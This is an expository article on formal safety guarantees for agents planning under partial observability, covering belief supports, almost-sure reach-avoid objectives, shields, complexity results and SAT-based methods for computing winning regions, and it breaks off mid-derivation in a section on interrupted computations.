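# Computational cutoffs and formal safety guarantees in planning under partial observability

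## What does it mean to guarantee safety when the agent cannot see the state?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Karl Johan Åström described the model in 1965 for operations research, and Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra brought it into artificial intelligence in the 1990s. It is used for tasks such as robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance.

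Most planning methods for POMDPs seek a high average reward, which can still allow an occasional disaster. A formal safety guarantee is a proof, derived from the model, that the agent will stay out of harmful states, or that the chance of entering one stays below a stated bound. One way to get such a proof is to compute every situation from which the agent can still avoid harm. The number of situations can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so people often cut the computation off with a limit on time, memory or depth. Determining what an unfinished computation proves requires first defining exactly what the finished one would have proved.

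### The model and the belief

A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a starting distribution over the states. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. $O(z \mid s',a)$ is the probability that the agent observes $z$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent sees only its own actions and observations, never the state itself.

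From these it can keep a belief: a probability distribution $b$ over states, given everything it has done and observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state. The factor in front weights that probability by how likely the observation $z$ is in that state, and dividing by the total probability of observing $z$ makes the results add up to one.

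The belief support is the set of states that have positive probability under the belief. Updating it takes no arithmetic. In *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014), the agent collects every state that the action could lead to from a state in the old support, then keeps those consistent with the new observation.

A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from the history of actions and observations.

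### Two doors

An agent faces two closed doors. The hidden state is either L or R, and the two look the same to the agent. In L, the left door leads to the goal and the right door to a crash; in R, the reverse is true. Goal and crash are both final, and the agent recognises them on arrival. There may also be a third action, "listen", which gives the agent a clue about the state without changing it. This problem resembles the "tiger" problem that Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman published in 1994, in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors.

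The agent's task is a reach-avoid specification: reach a goal state with probability one and enter a forbidden state with probability zero. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, write this as two conditions on a policy $\sigma$ and a starting belief $b$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^{\sigma}(\text{AVOID}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_b^{\sigma}(\text{REACH}) = 1$$

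A policy that meets both is winning from $b$, and a belief is winning if some policy is winning from it. The same definition applies to belief supports, for a reason explained below. A winning region is a set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region is the set of all winning supports.

Suppose first that the agent cannot listen. If it knows that the state is L, it can open the left door and reach the goal, so {L} is winning, and so is {R}. But {L,R} is not, because each door leads to a crash in one of the two states, and tossing a coin to choose between them still risks a crash. An algorithm that marked single states as safe or unsafe would mark both L and R as safe, which doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which one it is in. Safety computations under partial observability therefore have to work on sets of states. However, as Junges and colleagues point out, every nonempty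 subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that wins from every state in the support also wins from every state in the subset.

In version 1 of the example, the agent can also "listen", which reveals the true state with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives silence. This makes {L,R} winning. The agent listens until it gets an answer and only then opens a door, so it never crashes. The probability that it still has no answer after $n$ attempts is $2^{-n}$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so it reaches the goal with probability one.

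In version 2, "listen" always returns a side, which is correct with probability 0.85. Here {L,R} is not winning. Every finite sequence of answers is possible in both states, so the support remains {L,R} however lopsided the evidence gets. Opening either door therefore always carries a positive probability of a crash, and the agent cannot reach the goal without opening one.

That verdict can look pedantic once one puts numbers on it. Start from even odds. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the side it names by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3. If the agent listens until one side leads by $k$ answers and then opens that door, it crashes with probability

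$$\frac{1}{1+(17/3)^k}$$

A lead of five takes about seven listens on average and reduces the risk to 1 in 5,844. A lead of ten takes about fourteen and reduces it to roughly 1 in 34 million, but no lead reduces it to zero. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "limit-sure" when policies exist with success probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. Version 2 is limit-sure but not almost sure, because a larger lead always gives a better policy but no policy succeeds with probability 1.

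A small change to the sensor can determine whether the agent has a winning strategy. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a "revealing" tiger problem in which listening gives a correct hint with probability 0.80, a misleading hint with probability 0.15, and an unmistakable signal with probability 0.05. The agent can win with probability 1 by ignoring the hints and waiting for the unmistakable signal, which takes twenty listens on average.

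### Certain, almost sure, or merely unlikely

"Safe" can stand for several different claims about the two doors, and they need different evidence.

The simplest guarantee is certain avoidance, which means that no run the policy permits ever enters a crash state. For avoidance on its own, "certainly" and "with probability one" are equivalent, as Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) note in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*. If any permitted run crashes, it does so after finitely many steps, so the probability of reaching that crash is at least a product of finitely many positive probabilities, which is itself positive. Certain avoidance is possible even in version 2, where the agent can listen for ever, but it is useless there, which is why most specifications add a goal.

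Version 1 allows almost-sure reach-avoid. Avoidance is still certain, but reaching the goal is not, because the silence could continue forever and the agent would never open a door. That infinite run has probability zero, and "almost surely" allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero.

The third claim is that the chance of violating the safety requirement stays below a chosen threshold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) deals with claims of this sort in models where the agent does see the state. In version 2, listening until one side leads by five keeps the chance of a crash well below a threshold of one in a thousand. But this depends heavily on the sensor being right 85% of the time. If it were right only 55% of the time, the same policy would crash in about 27% of runs.

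One reason to insist on an almost-sure guarantee, even though it rules out a policy with a one-in-34-million risk, is that it still holds when the model's probabilities are wrong, as the next argument shows. Another is that it is decidable. Asadi and colleagues collect the known results. An algorithm can decide almost-sure reachability for every POMDP, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the success probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 (limit-sure reachability), or whether it can reach a given threshold. Belly and colleagues prove that when the only objective is to avoid harm, if policies can do so with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy does so with probability exactly 1. Limit-sure problems like the one in version 2 therefore come from the requirement to reach a goal.

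### Why only the support matters

Take two beliefs with the same support, say 50–50 and 99–1 between L and R. Under a fixed policy, the probability of any event is a weighted average over the possible starting states:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^{\sigma}(E) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma}(E)$$

An average of probabilities with positive weights is zero only if they are all zero, and one only if they are all one. So if a policy crashes with probability zero and reaches the goal with probability one from the first belief, it does so from every state in the support, and therefore from the second belief too, whatever weights the two beliefs assign to those states.

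The exact values of the positive transition probabilities don't matter either. For almost-sure reachability, it is enough to consider policies that depend only on the current support, a known result that Belly and colleagues also use. Under such a policy, the future depends on the true state and the current support, and there are finitely many such pairs. Avoiding the crash means that no sequence of possible steps leads to it. Now suppose that every pair the agent can get into has some path to the goal. Then there is a number of steps $n$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, from any of these pairs, the agent reaches the goal within $n$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The chance of missing the goal for $kn$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. Replacing the model's positive probabilities with other positive probabilities changes $\varepsilon$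 but keeps it positive.

In version 1, then, it makes no difference to the verdict whether listening reveals the state half the time or once in a thousand attempts. The agent waits longer and {L,R} is still winning. What counts is the graph of the model, meaning which transitions and which observations are possible at all. (Noisy observations fit into this picture if one makes the latest observation part of the state, so that a possible observation becomes a possible transition.)

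A path to the goal has to exist from each state in the support, not just from the support as a whole. In a modified version 1, listening in L gives "left" half the time and silence otherwise, while listening in R always gives silence. From {L,R}, listening then leads either to {L} or back to {L,R}. If the supports are treated as ordinary states and both outcomes have positive probability, the agent eventually reaches {L} and the computation reports success. But if the true state is R, "left" never comes, and the agent can never rule out L. Junges and colleagues present the question about the POMDP as equivalent to the one about this simplified process on supports. Belly and colleagues give a counterexample of the same kind as the silent R, so the equivalence holds in only one direction. The simplified process is exact for avoidance, but for reaching a goal it can give a false "yes" unless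 the algorithm also checks the individual states.

### How a shield works

A shield uses a winning region to restrict an agent's actions while it runs. The shield tracks the belief support after every action and observation. Before each step, it computes every support that each available action could lead to under any possible observation, and allows the action only if all of those supports lie in the winning region. The agent chooses freely among the allowed actions. The agent can be a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, even if it is completely untrained.

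For version 1 the maximal winning region consists of {L,R}, {L}, {R} and the goal, and the shield looks like this:

| Current support | Listen | Open left | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L,R} | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| {L} | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| {R} | allowed | blocked | allowed |

Avoidance follows by induction. The agent starts inside the region, every allowed action keeps it inside, and no support in the region contains a crash state. Tracking the support without filtering the actions is not enough, because the support lists only the states the agent may be in, not the states an action may lead to. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues gave learning agents the current support as an extra input but no shield, and those agents still made unsafe choices.

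The agent must also always be able to stay inside the region. Suppose a computation for version 1 returned only {L,R} and the goal. Both entries are correct, but listening at {L,R} may lead to {L}, which is missing. The shield would therefore block listening as well as both doors, leaving the agent with no allowed action. To prevent this, Junges and colleagues require a "deadlock-free" region, in which every support has at least one action that stays inside. If the agent must also reach a goal, the region must contain a path to it.

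Even then, the shield cannot make the agent finish. At {L} it allows both opening the left door and listening again, so the agent can listen forever without breaking a rule. The remedy is a fairness condition on the policy, which both Junges and colleagues and Carr and colleagues phrase as taking every allowed action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. It is safer to read this as requiring the policy to give each allowed action at least some fixed positive probability at every step, because a policy can take every action infinitely often and still never succeed. Suppose a hidden state flips between two phases at every step, and one action can succeed only in the first phase and another only in the second. A policy that strictly alternates between the two actions takes each infinitely often but may always take them in the wrong phase, whereas a policy that randomises will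 eventually take one in the right phase.

The condition is mild because many reinforcement-learning agents already randomise while they explore. However, it doesn't limit how long the agent may take, and it isn't needed for avoidance alone.

### Sound, complete, and the direction of an error

A method is sound if its positive answers are always true, and complete if it finds a positive answer whenever one exists. A program that runs out of time on version 1 and reports only {L} and {R} as winning is sound but has missed {L,R}. A program that reports {L,R} as winning in version 2 because a million simulated runs went well is unsound. An under-approximation is a computed set or value that is guaranteed to be no larger than the true one, and an over-approximation is guaranteed to be no smaller. For winning regions, under-approximation is cautious because the shield may forbid too much, but every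 support it relies on really is winning. For the graph of the model, over-approximation is cautious because an extra transition gives the agent one more thing to guard against.

### The guarantee belongs to the model

All of these guarantees are theorems about a model. They hold of the world only if the model's graph omits no real transition.

To see what an omission costs, compute the shield for version 1 and run it in a world that is really version 2. The agent listens and hears "left". According to the model only L can produce that answer, so the tracked support becomes {L} and the shield allows the left door. The agent then crashes with probability 0.15, where the proof had promised zero. (If it had listened again and heard "right", the support would have become empty, which would at least have exposed the fault.)

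The opposite mistake does less damage. Suppose the model is version 1 but the real microphone is dead, so listening always gives silence. The shield never lets the agent open a door blindly, so the agent never crashes, but it never reaches the goal either. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoidance alone stays valid if the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains spurious ones, but that a shield for reach-avoid needs the graph to be exactly right.

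The direction is easy to get backwards. In that paper, the sentence introducing the avoidance theorem requires every transition in the model to exist in reality, which reverses the paper's correct formal definition. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) has the same reversal in its formula, but the sentence after the formula is correct.

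Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu argue that exact probabilities are hard to obtain, while the physical limits of a system, which determine the graph of possible transitions, are often known. That is plausible for a robot on a grid and less so for a busy road. Data can show that a transition is possible but cannot rule one out. A transition with probability 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a thousand trials. Claims about the probability of harm also require the transition probabilities, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that the requirement of knowing the safety-relevant dynamics is "seldom met in practice". In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities could violate the safety requirement. Their own shields guard against the worst case within ranges that contain the true probabilities with high confidence, so the guarantee holds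 only with that confidence.

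## How fast does the cost of an exact winning region grow?

If a model's graph is correct, its maximal winning region is well defined and finite, and a program that runs long enough will find it. The time this takes depends surprisingly little on the model's number of states. Exact methods have failed on a model with 65 states and succeeded on one with 25,000.

### Supports multiply faster than states

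When the agent can see the state, a program can work out in polynomial time where the agent can reach the goal with probability one. "Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. When the agent can't see the state, the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the number of states. This means that exponential time is enough to solve it, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time translates quickly into this one. Christel Baier, Marcus Größer and Nathalie Bertrand found an exponential-time algorithm for reaching a goal, and Chatterjee and colleagues proved the matching hardness in 2009. (It is much cheaper to ask whether the agent has any chance at all of reaching the goal. That only takes a search for a path in the graph.)

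The exponential comes from the number of supports. If $n$ states all look alike, the agent's support can be any nonempty subset of them, which gives $2^n-1$ possibilities. If the observations sort the states into groups of sizes $n_1,\dots,n_m$, a support never mixes two groups, and the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(2^{n_i}-1\right)$$

The largest group dominates this sum. In Obstacle(8), a test problem from Junges and colleagues, a robot that is unsure of its position has to cross a grid with traps. The model has 65 states, four observations and $2.9\times10^{17}$ supports, which is $2^{58}$, so 58 of the 65 states must share one observation. A program that listed a billion supports per second would need nine years to list them all, and adding one more state with that observation would double the time to eighteen years.

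That figure counts every possible support, though the agent may only ever encounter a few. Chatterjee and colleagues built a family of models in which it encounters exponentially many. The agent is in one of several loops of rooms that all look the same, and the lengths of the loops are the first few prime numbers. There is one numbered action for each loop. Each moves the agent one room along, except that action $i$ is fatal in the last room of loop $i$. Half the time the agent instead returns to the start, which it can recognise. A final action, #, is safe only in the last room of a loop.

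If at least one loop would not yet have the agent in its last room, that loop's numbered action is safe, while # might be fatal. Once every loop would have the agent in its last room, any numbered action might be fatal and only # is safe. This first happens after a number of steps equal to the product of all the loop lengths. With ten loops, the model has 131 states and the agent has to count to 6,469,693,230. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that any policy with less memory, randomised or not, has a positive chance of crashing.

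The chance of getting that far without a restart is about one in $2^{6.5\text{ billion}}$. Much of this effort therefore goes into a situation that will almost certainly never occur, but that an almost-sure guarantee still has to cover. The agent itself needs little memory at run time, because a 33-bit counter can count that high and tracking a support takes only one bit per state. The exponential computation comes beforehand, in working out which actions are safe in each of those 6.5 billion situations.

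### Why no algorithm gets around it

The hardness proof relies on a support being able to serve as a computer's memory. The large number of supports doesn't by itself prove that the problem is hard, since an algorithm might skip most of them.

For example, a POMDP can encode a machine with a tape of $n$ cells, each holding 0 or 1. The hidden part of the POMDP's state is a single randomly chosen cell and its symbol, so it has only $2n$ possible values. The agent doesn't know which cell was chosen, so its support has one entry for every cell. Together, these entries give the contents of the whole tape, for which there are $2^n$ possibilities. The agent has to run the machine's program by announcing the symbol under the machine's reading head at every step. If it announces a wrong symbol, the run fails with positive probability, because the hidden cell may be the one under the head. To succeed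 with probability one, the agent therefore has to simulate the machine faithfully, possibly for exponentially many steps.

Chatterjee and colleagues start from machines in which an agent makes some choices and an opponent makes others, and they replace the opponent with random draws. The draws that would expose a cheating agent may be extremely unlikely. For a model with $n$ states, the paper's lower bound on their probability is $(1/n)^{2^n}$. The proof still works because it only requires that probability to be positive.

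The problem can still take exponential time when the agent is certain to learn the exact state again and again. Belly and colleagues studied POMDPs of this kind. For objectives about what happens infinitely often, the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the cases they show to be decidable. One of their examples has $n+2$ states and a single action, and the agent has no chance of learning the state until at least $2^n-1$ steps have passed. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that in a class of this kind an algorithm can also decide whether success probabilities get arbitrarily close to 1, which no algorithm can do for POMDPs in general. That problem is EXPTIME-complete too.

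### Proved hardness and assumed hardness

EXPTIME-hardness doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers with enough extra time can solve strictly more problems (the time hierarchy theorem). Therefore, some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm. Those problems all translate into almost-sure reachability, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm either. This is a worst-case result, and some methods may still be fast on the models people care about.

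Many other lower bounds in computer science rest on conjectures. One of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses with three entries each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it is false, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, and Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

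$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis may still be true, but they now need a different justification. One example comes from 2022, when Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi studied planning in "observable" POMDPs, in which clearly different beliefs lead to clearly different observations. They gave an algorithm for near-optimal planning that is only slightly slower than polynomial, and they used the hypothesis to show that one can't do much better. The algorithm still works because only the lower bound relied on the hypothesis. The proof that almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete never used it.

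A proof that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the search for small policies described below, but not for the general problem. Whether P = NP was still an open question in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

The new 3-SAT algorithm won't speed up that search in practice either. If the logarithms are base 2 and the hidden constant is 1, the exponent at a million variables is still $0.97n$. Fortnow predicts in the same post that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning. Practical SAT solvers use that technique to back up from each dead end and record what caused it.

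### Compact models add a second exponential

These growth rates are relative to the length of a list of states, but people rarely write models as lists. They write a short program over variables, such as a position, a battery level and a flag for each door. Ten yes-or-no variables describe 1,024 states in a few lines, and if all those states look alike, they have about $1.8\times10^{308}$ supports. In general, $m$ such variables give $2^m$ states and up to $2^{2^m}-1$ supports.

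In *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004), Jussi Rintanen proved that this second exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. Deciding whether a plan with success probability 1 exists is complete for doubly exponential time when the model is given in compact form. With full observation, the problem already takes exponential time for compact models. The meaning of "exponential in the size of the model" therefore depends on whether size refers to the number of states or the length of the program that describes them.

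### Writing out the support graph

The most direct exact method builds the graph of supports and prunes it. Starting from the agent's initial support, it computes the next support for every action and every possible observation, adds any new ones to a list, and carries on until nothing new appears. Then it prunes:

1. Delete every support that contains a crash state.
2. Delete every action that could lead to a deleted support, and every support that has no action left. Repeat until nothing changes.
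3. In each remaining support, check that every individual state still has a path to the goal using the remaining actions. Delete any support that fails and return to step 2.

The surviving supports are exactly the winning supports the agent can encounter, and an agent that picks at random among the surviving actions wins from any of them.

In the silent-R example, listening never gives an answer if the true state is R. After step 2, {L,R} still has "listen", but state R has no path to the goal, so the algorithm deletes {L,R} in step 3.

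The algorithm deletes at least one support before each return to step 2, so the pruning takes polynomial time in the size of the graph. The only difficulty is the size of the graph itself. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, timed an explicit solver of this kind with a 30-minute limit. On Hallway, where a robot must navigate a grid with traps, the solver took 129 seconds for 3,573 states and ran out of time at 4,189. On RockSample, where a rover must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, it solved a model with 25,173 states in 197 seconds.

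The likely reason is that the rover always knows where it is and is unsure only about which rocks are good. Each rock is known good, known bad or unknown, so nine rocks give at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ combinations for each configuration of the things the rover can see. The Hallway robot starts at an unknown position within an area, and any of its moves may fail, so there are far more possible sets of places where it might be.

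### Compressing the graph with decision diagrams

The exact method may need less memory if it stores its sets of supports as decision diagrams. A decision diagram represents a set of supports as a flowchart of yes-or-no tests (is state 1 in the support? is state 2?), always in the same order, with branches merged wherever they continue identically. Diagrams can be very small for regular sets. For example, the set of all nonempty supports over 58 lookalike states has $2.9\times10^{17}$ members, but its diagram needs only 58 tests. A set without such regularity can need a diagram about as large as the list it replaces.

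Junges and colleagues wrote a translator that turns a POMDP into a short description of its support graph, with one bit for each state. It splits each step in two, first choosing an action and an observation that could follow, then updating all the bits at once. Storm, a program that checks properties of probabilistic models, builds the diagrams from this description and computes the maximal winning region. The diagrams are often large even though the descriptions are always small, and Storm finished on only three of their twelve test problems.

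### Searching for a small policy with a SAT solver

The prime-loop models need an enormous memory, but most practical tasks don't. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies therefore ask only whether there is a winning policy with at most $\mu$ memory states. For a small fixed $\mu$, this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a small policy is short to write down and can be checked by searching a graph. Even a randomised policy can be written down without exact probabilities, because all that matters is which actions get a positive one.

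That makes the problem suitable for a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula. Junges and colleagues use a slightly adapted version of the formula. With no memory beyond the current observation, it has these variables:

- $A_{z,a}$ is true if the policy may take action $a$ after observation $z$.
- $C_s$ is true if the policy can bring the world into state $s$.
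- $P_{s,j}$ is true if the policy has a path from $s$ to the goal of at most $j$ steps.

The formula requires $C_s$ to be true for the starting states and false for crash states. If $C_s$ is true and the policy may take an action there, $C$ must also be true for every state that could follow. Finally, every state the agent can get into before the goal needs a path to the goal of at most $k$ steps:

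$$C_s \rightarrow P_{s,k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{s,j} \leftrightarrow \bigvee_{a}\Big(A_{\mathrm{obs}(s),a} \wedge \bigvee_{s'} P_{s',j-1}\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{obs}(s)$ is the observation that state $s$ produces, and $s'$ runs over the states that action $a$ can lead to from $s$. To add memory, we pair each state with a memory state and let the solver choose how the memory changes. The number of clauses grows with $k$, the square of $\mu$ and the square of the number of states, so it stays polynomial.

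This method bounds the policy's memory by $\mu$ and the path length by $k$. Any policy the solver finds is winning, whatever the bounds, but a proof that there is none rules out only policies within them. If $k$ is set to the number of states times $\mu$, the path bound excludes no further policies, because a shortest path never visits the same pair of state and memory state twice. The memory bound still limits the result. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies recommend starting with a small $k$ and raising it when the solver finds nothing.

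On Hallway, two memory states were enough. The solver found policies for models with up to 39,273 states, more than nine times the size at which the explicit method failed, and took 19 minutes on the largest. On Escape, where a robot has to stay away from a randomly moving pursuer, the solver showed that four memory states are too few and found policies with five. It took 505 seconds on the largest Escape model, which has 20,739 states, while the explicit method timed out at 10,003 states. These times exclude generating the formulas, which takes polynomial time.

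The method stops being useful when the simplest winning policy needs a lot of memory. The ten-loop example would require a $\mu$ of about 6.5 billion. Chatterjee and colleagues write that the general problem has no efficient translation into SAT, assuming NP and EXPTIME are different classes.

### Building up a region from shortcuts

A shield needs a large set of winning supports, but the SAT search returns one policy for one starting point. Junges and colleagues adapt the search to accumulate a winning region without fixing $\mu$ or $k$ in advance.

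They explain the idea with a small maze. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Passages lead down from its left end, middle and right end, through cells 6, 7 and 8. The middle passage ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so 6, 7 and 8 look alike. From cell 6 or 8, the agent has to go up, walk to the middle and go down through cell 7. A policy without memory can't do this, because it would have to go up in 6 and 8 but down in 7. It can win from cells 1 and 5, though, because the agent never passes through 6 or 8.

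The algorithm finds that easy policy first and records it as a shortcut, a new action that leads straight to the goal from any state where the recorded policy wins and to a crash from everywhere else. In the extended model, a memoryless policy wins from {6,8} by going up and taking the shortcut. In the real maze, this policy uses memory, because the agent has to remember that it has switched to the recorded policy, but the solver found it without searching for policies with memory.

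A shortcut stands for one fixed policy. If that policy wins from cell 1 and from cell 5, it also wins when the agent doesn't know which of the two cells it is in. Judging states one at a time is therefore sound here, even though it wrongly made {L,R} look safe in the two-door problem. There, {L} and {R} are winning under different policies, so no single shortcut covers both.

Ranks take over the job of the path bound $k$. Every state gets a real number $R_s$, and every state the agent can get into before the goal must have an allowed action that may lead to a state with a lower rank:

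$$C_s \rightarrow \bigvee_{a}\Big(A_{\mathrm{obs}(s),a} \wedge \bigvee_{s'} R_s > R_{s'}\Big)$$

If the rank falls at every step, a path can't revisit a state, and since there are finitely many states, it must end at the goal. Ranks handle paths of any length with a formula of fixed size, whereas the $P_{s,j}$ variables need a new copy for every step. But ranks are real numbers, which a plain SAT solver can't compare, so Junges and colleagues use Z3, an SMT solver that combines logic with simple arithmetic.

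In outline, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Settle the easy cases with fast graph searches that treat the state as visible. If an agent that sees everything can't rule out a crash from some state, an agent that sees less can't either.
2. Ask the solver for a policy, possibly using shortcuts, that wins from at least one support not yet in the region.
3. Keep that policy's choices and ask for more states from which they also win.
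4. Add the new supports to the region, make them available as shortcuts, and repeat from step 2 until the solver finds nothing new.

The final version encodes the shortcuts as extra variables in the formula instead of extra actions in the model, so it doesn't have to rebuild everything in each round. The algorithm stores only the largest winning supports, since all of their nonempty subsets are winning too. This lets it handle regions too large to list. For example, a single winning support of 86 states represents $7.7\times10^{25}$ supports but takes only 86 bits to store.

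The region contains only winning supports after every round. When the solver finds no new ones, the region may still not be maximal, because some supports may need a kind of memory that shortcuts don't provide. Adding memory to the model can make the method complete, but it causes the exponential growth that the method was meant to avoid.

### What the running times depend on

Junges and colleagues compared the three approaches on twelve grid-world problems, using one core of a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. These are eight of the twelve, in order of size:

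| Problem | States | Supports | Decision diagrams | SAT with best bounds | Incremental, first policy | Incremental, until nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | $1.1\times10^{9}$ | 6 s | 1 s | under 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | out of memory | 195 s | under 1 s | 30 s |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 219 s | 2 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | $7.4\times10^{19}$ | out of memory | under 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
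| Rocks(4) | 331 | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | 400 s | 120 s | 17 s | 19 s |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | time-out | time-out | 226 s | 753 s |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | $4.4\times10^{11}$ | time-out | 270 s | 576 s | 613 s |
| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | time-out | 53 s | 40 s | 745 s |

Decision diagrams give the maximal winning region, so their times are best compared with the last column. The SAT method looks for one policy from the starting point, so its times are best compared with the second-to-last column, where the incremental method does the same. The SAT times also understate the work involved, because they exclude the time Junges and colleagues spent searching by hand for the best $\mu$ and $k$. With fixed bounds of two memory states and $k=30$, the SAT method timed out on six of the twelve problems and could not find a policy for either Obstacle problem. The best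 bounds they found for the Obstacle problems used five or six memory states.

Only the incremental method finished on every problem. Junges and colleagues report that its results coincided with the maximal regions on their benchmarks, but decision diagrams finished on only three problems within the limits, so this experiment can confirm the match for those three at most. For several others, including Rocks(6) and Avoid(7,4), confirmation hardly matters because the region contains practically every support. A comparison with the true maximum would have been informative on Refuel(7,7), where the region contains $2.1\times10^{8}$ of $7.4\times10^{19}$ supports, and on Obstacle(8), where it contains about one in 760, but decision diagrams ran out of memory on both.

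The number of states is a very poor predictor of the exact method's running time. Decision diagrams handled 331 states in Rocks(4) but failed on 65 in Obstacle(8). The number of supports isn't reliable either, since Rocks(4) has only 350,000 and took longer than Refuel(6,8), which has 560 trillion. Running time depends on how regular the sets are for decision diagrams, and on how many supports the agent can actually encounter for the explicit method. Junges and colleagues didn't time an explicit method, but it might well have been faster than the diagrams on Rocks(4), which has so few supports.

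The best predictors of the SAT method's solving time are the memory that the simplest winning policy needs and the length of its paths to the goal. Refuel(7,7) has more supports than Obstacle(8) and over four times as many states, but the solver took less than a second on Refuel(7,7) and 195 seconds on Obstacle(8). The best bounds were two memory states and $k=15$ for Refuel(7,7), compared with five memory states and $k=50$ for Obstacle(8).

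The incremental method's time depends on how many solver calls it makes and how hard each call is. Rocks(6) took 13,650 calls to finish and Avoid(7,4) took 1,027, but their total times were about the same. On Evade(7,2), finding the first policy took a single call that lasted 576 seconds. For this method, the number of states does help predict the time to finish. Their rank correlation across all twelve problems is about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for the number of supports, which suggests that the number of supports does not drive the method's running time on problems like these. But twelve problems is a small sample, and some times are far from what the number of states would predict. Rocks(6) has less than three times as many states as Refuel(7,7) but took 250 times as long.

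The better predictors are how much memory a winning policy needs and how many supports the agent can encounter, but one usually has to run the computation to learn either.

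## If the computation is stopped early, what has been proved?

What a stopped run has proved depends mainly on whether the program was adding supports or deleting them. A program can start from the goal and add each support from which it finds a way to win. If it stops early, every support on its list is winning, but some winning supports are still missing. A program can also start with every support that contains no crash state and delete those from which harm turns out to be unavoidable. If it stops early, its list may still contain supports that it would have deleted later.

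### A passage that still counts as safe

This example adds an archway to version 1 of the two doors, in which listening sometimes reveals the state. The archway leads from the room into a one-way passage with three cells, P1, P2 and P3, followed by a crash. In the passage, the agent can see which cell it is in but can only walk on.

Suppose the agent only has to avoid the crash, and a program uses the shrinking method to find where the agent can do so. The list starts with {L,R}, {L}, {R}, the goal, P1, P2 and P3. In the first round the program deletes P3, because the only action there leads to the crash. It keeps P2, because walking on from P2 leads to P3, and P3 was still on the list when the round began. The program deletes P2 in the second round and P1 in the third, and a fourth round changes nothing.

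Suppose a time limit stops the program after the first round. It has removed only P3, so P1 and P2 are still listed as safe. A shield built on this list lets the agent go through the archway to P1 and then on to P2. The only action at P2 leads to P3, so the shield blocks it and leaves the agent with no allowed action. The agent can't stand still in this model, so the crash became unavoidable once the shield allowed it through the archway.

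A growing run on the same model, for the full reach-avoid task, first adds {L} and {R}, because one door leads straight to the goal from each. It then adds {L,R}, but it never adds a cell of the passage. If the time limit stops the run before it adds {L,R}, the shield can't help an agent that hasn't heard an answer yet, but it still keeps the agent out of the passage.

### What k rounds of shrinking prove

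The interrupted list does prove something. Write $\mathrm{Post}(B,a)$ for the set of supports that action $a$ can lead to from support $B$, one for each possible observation. The shrinking run computes

$$W_0=\{B : B\text{ contains no crash state}\}$$

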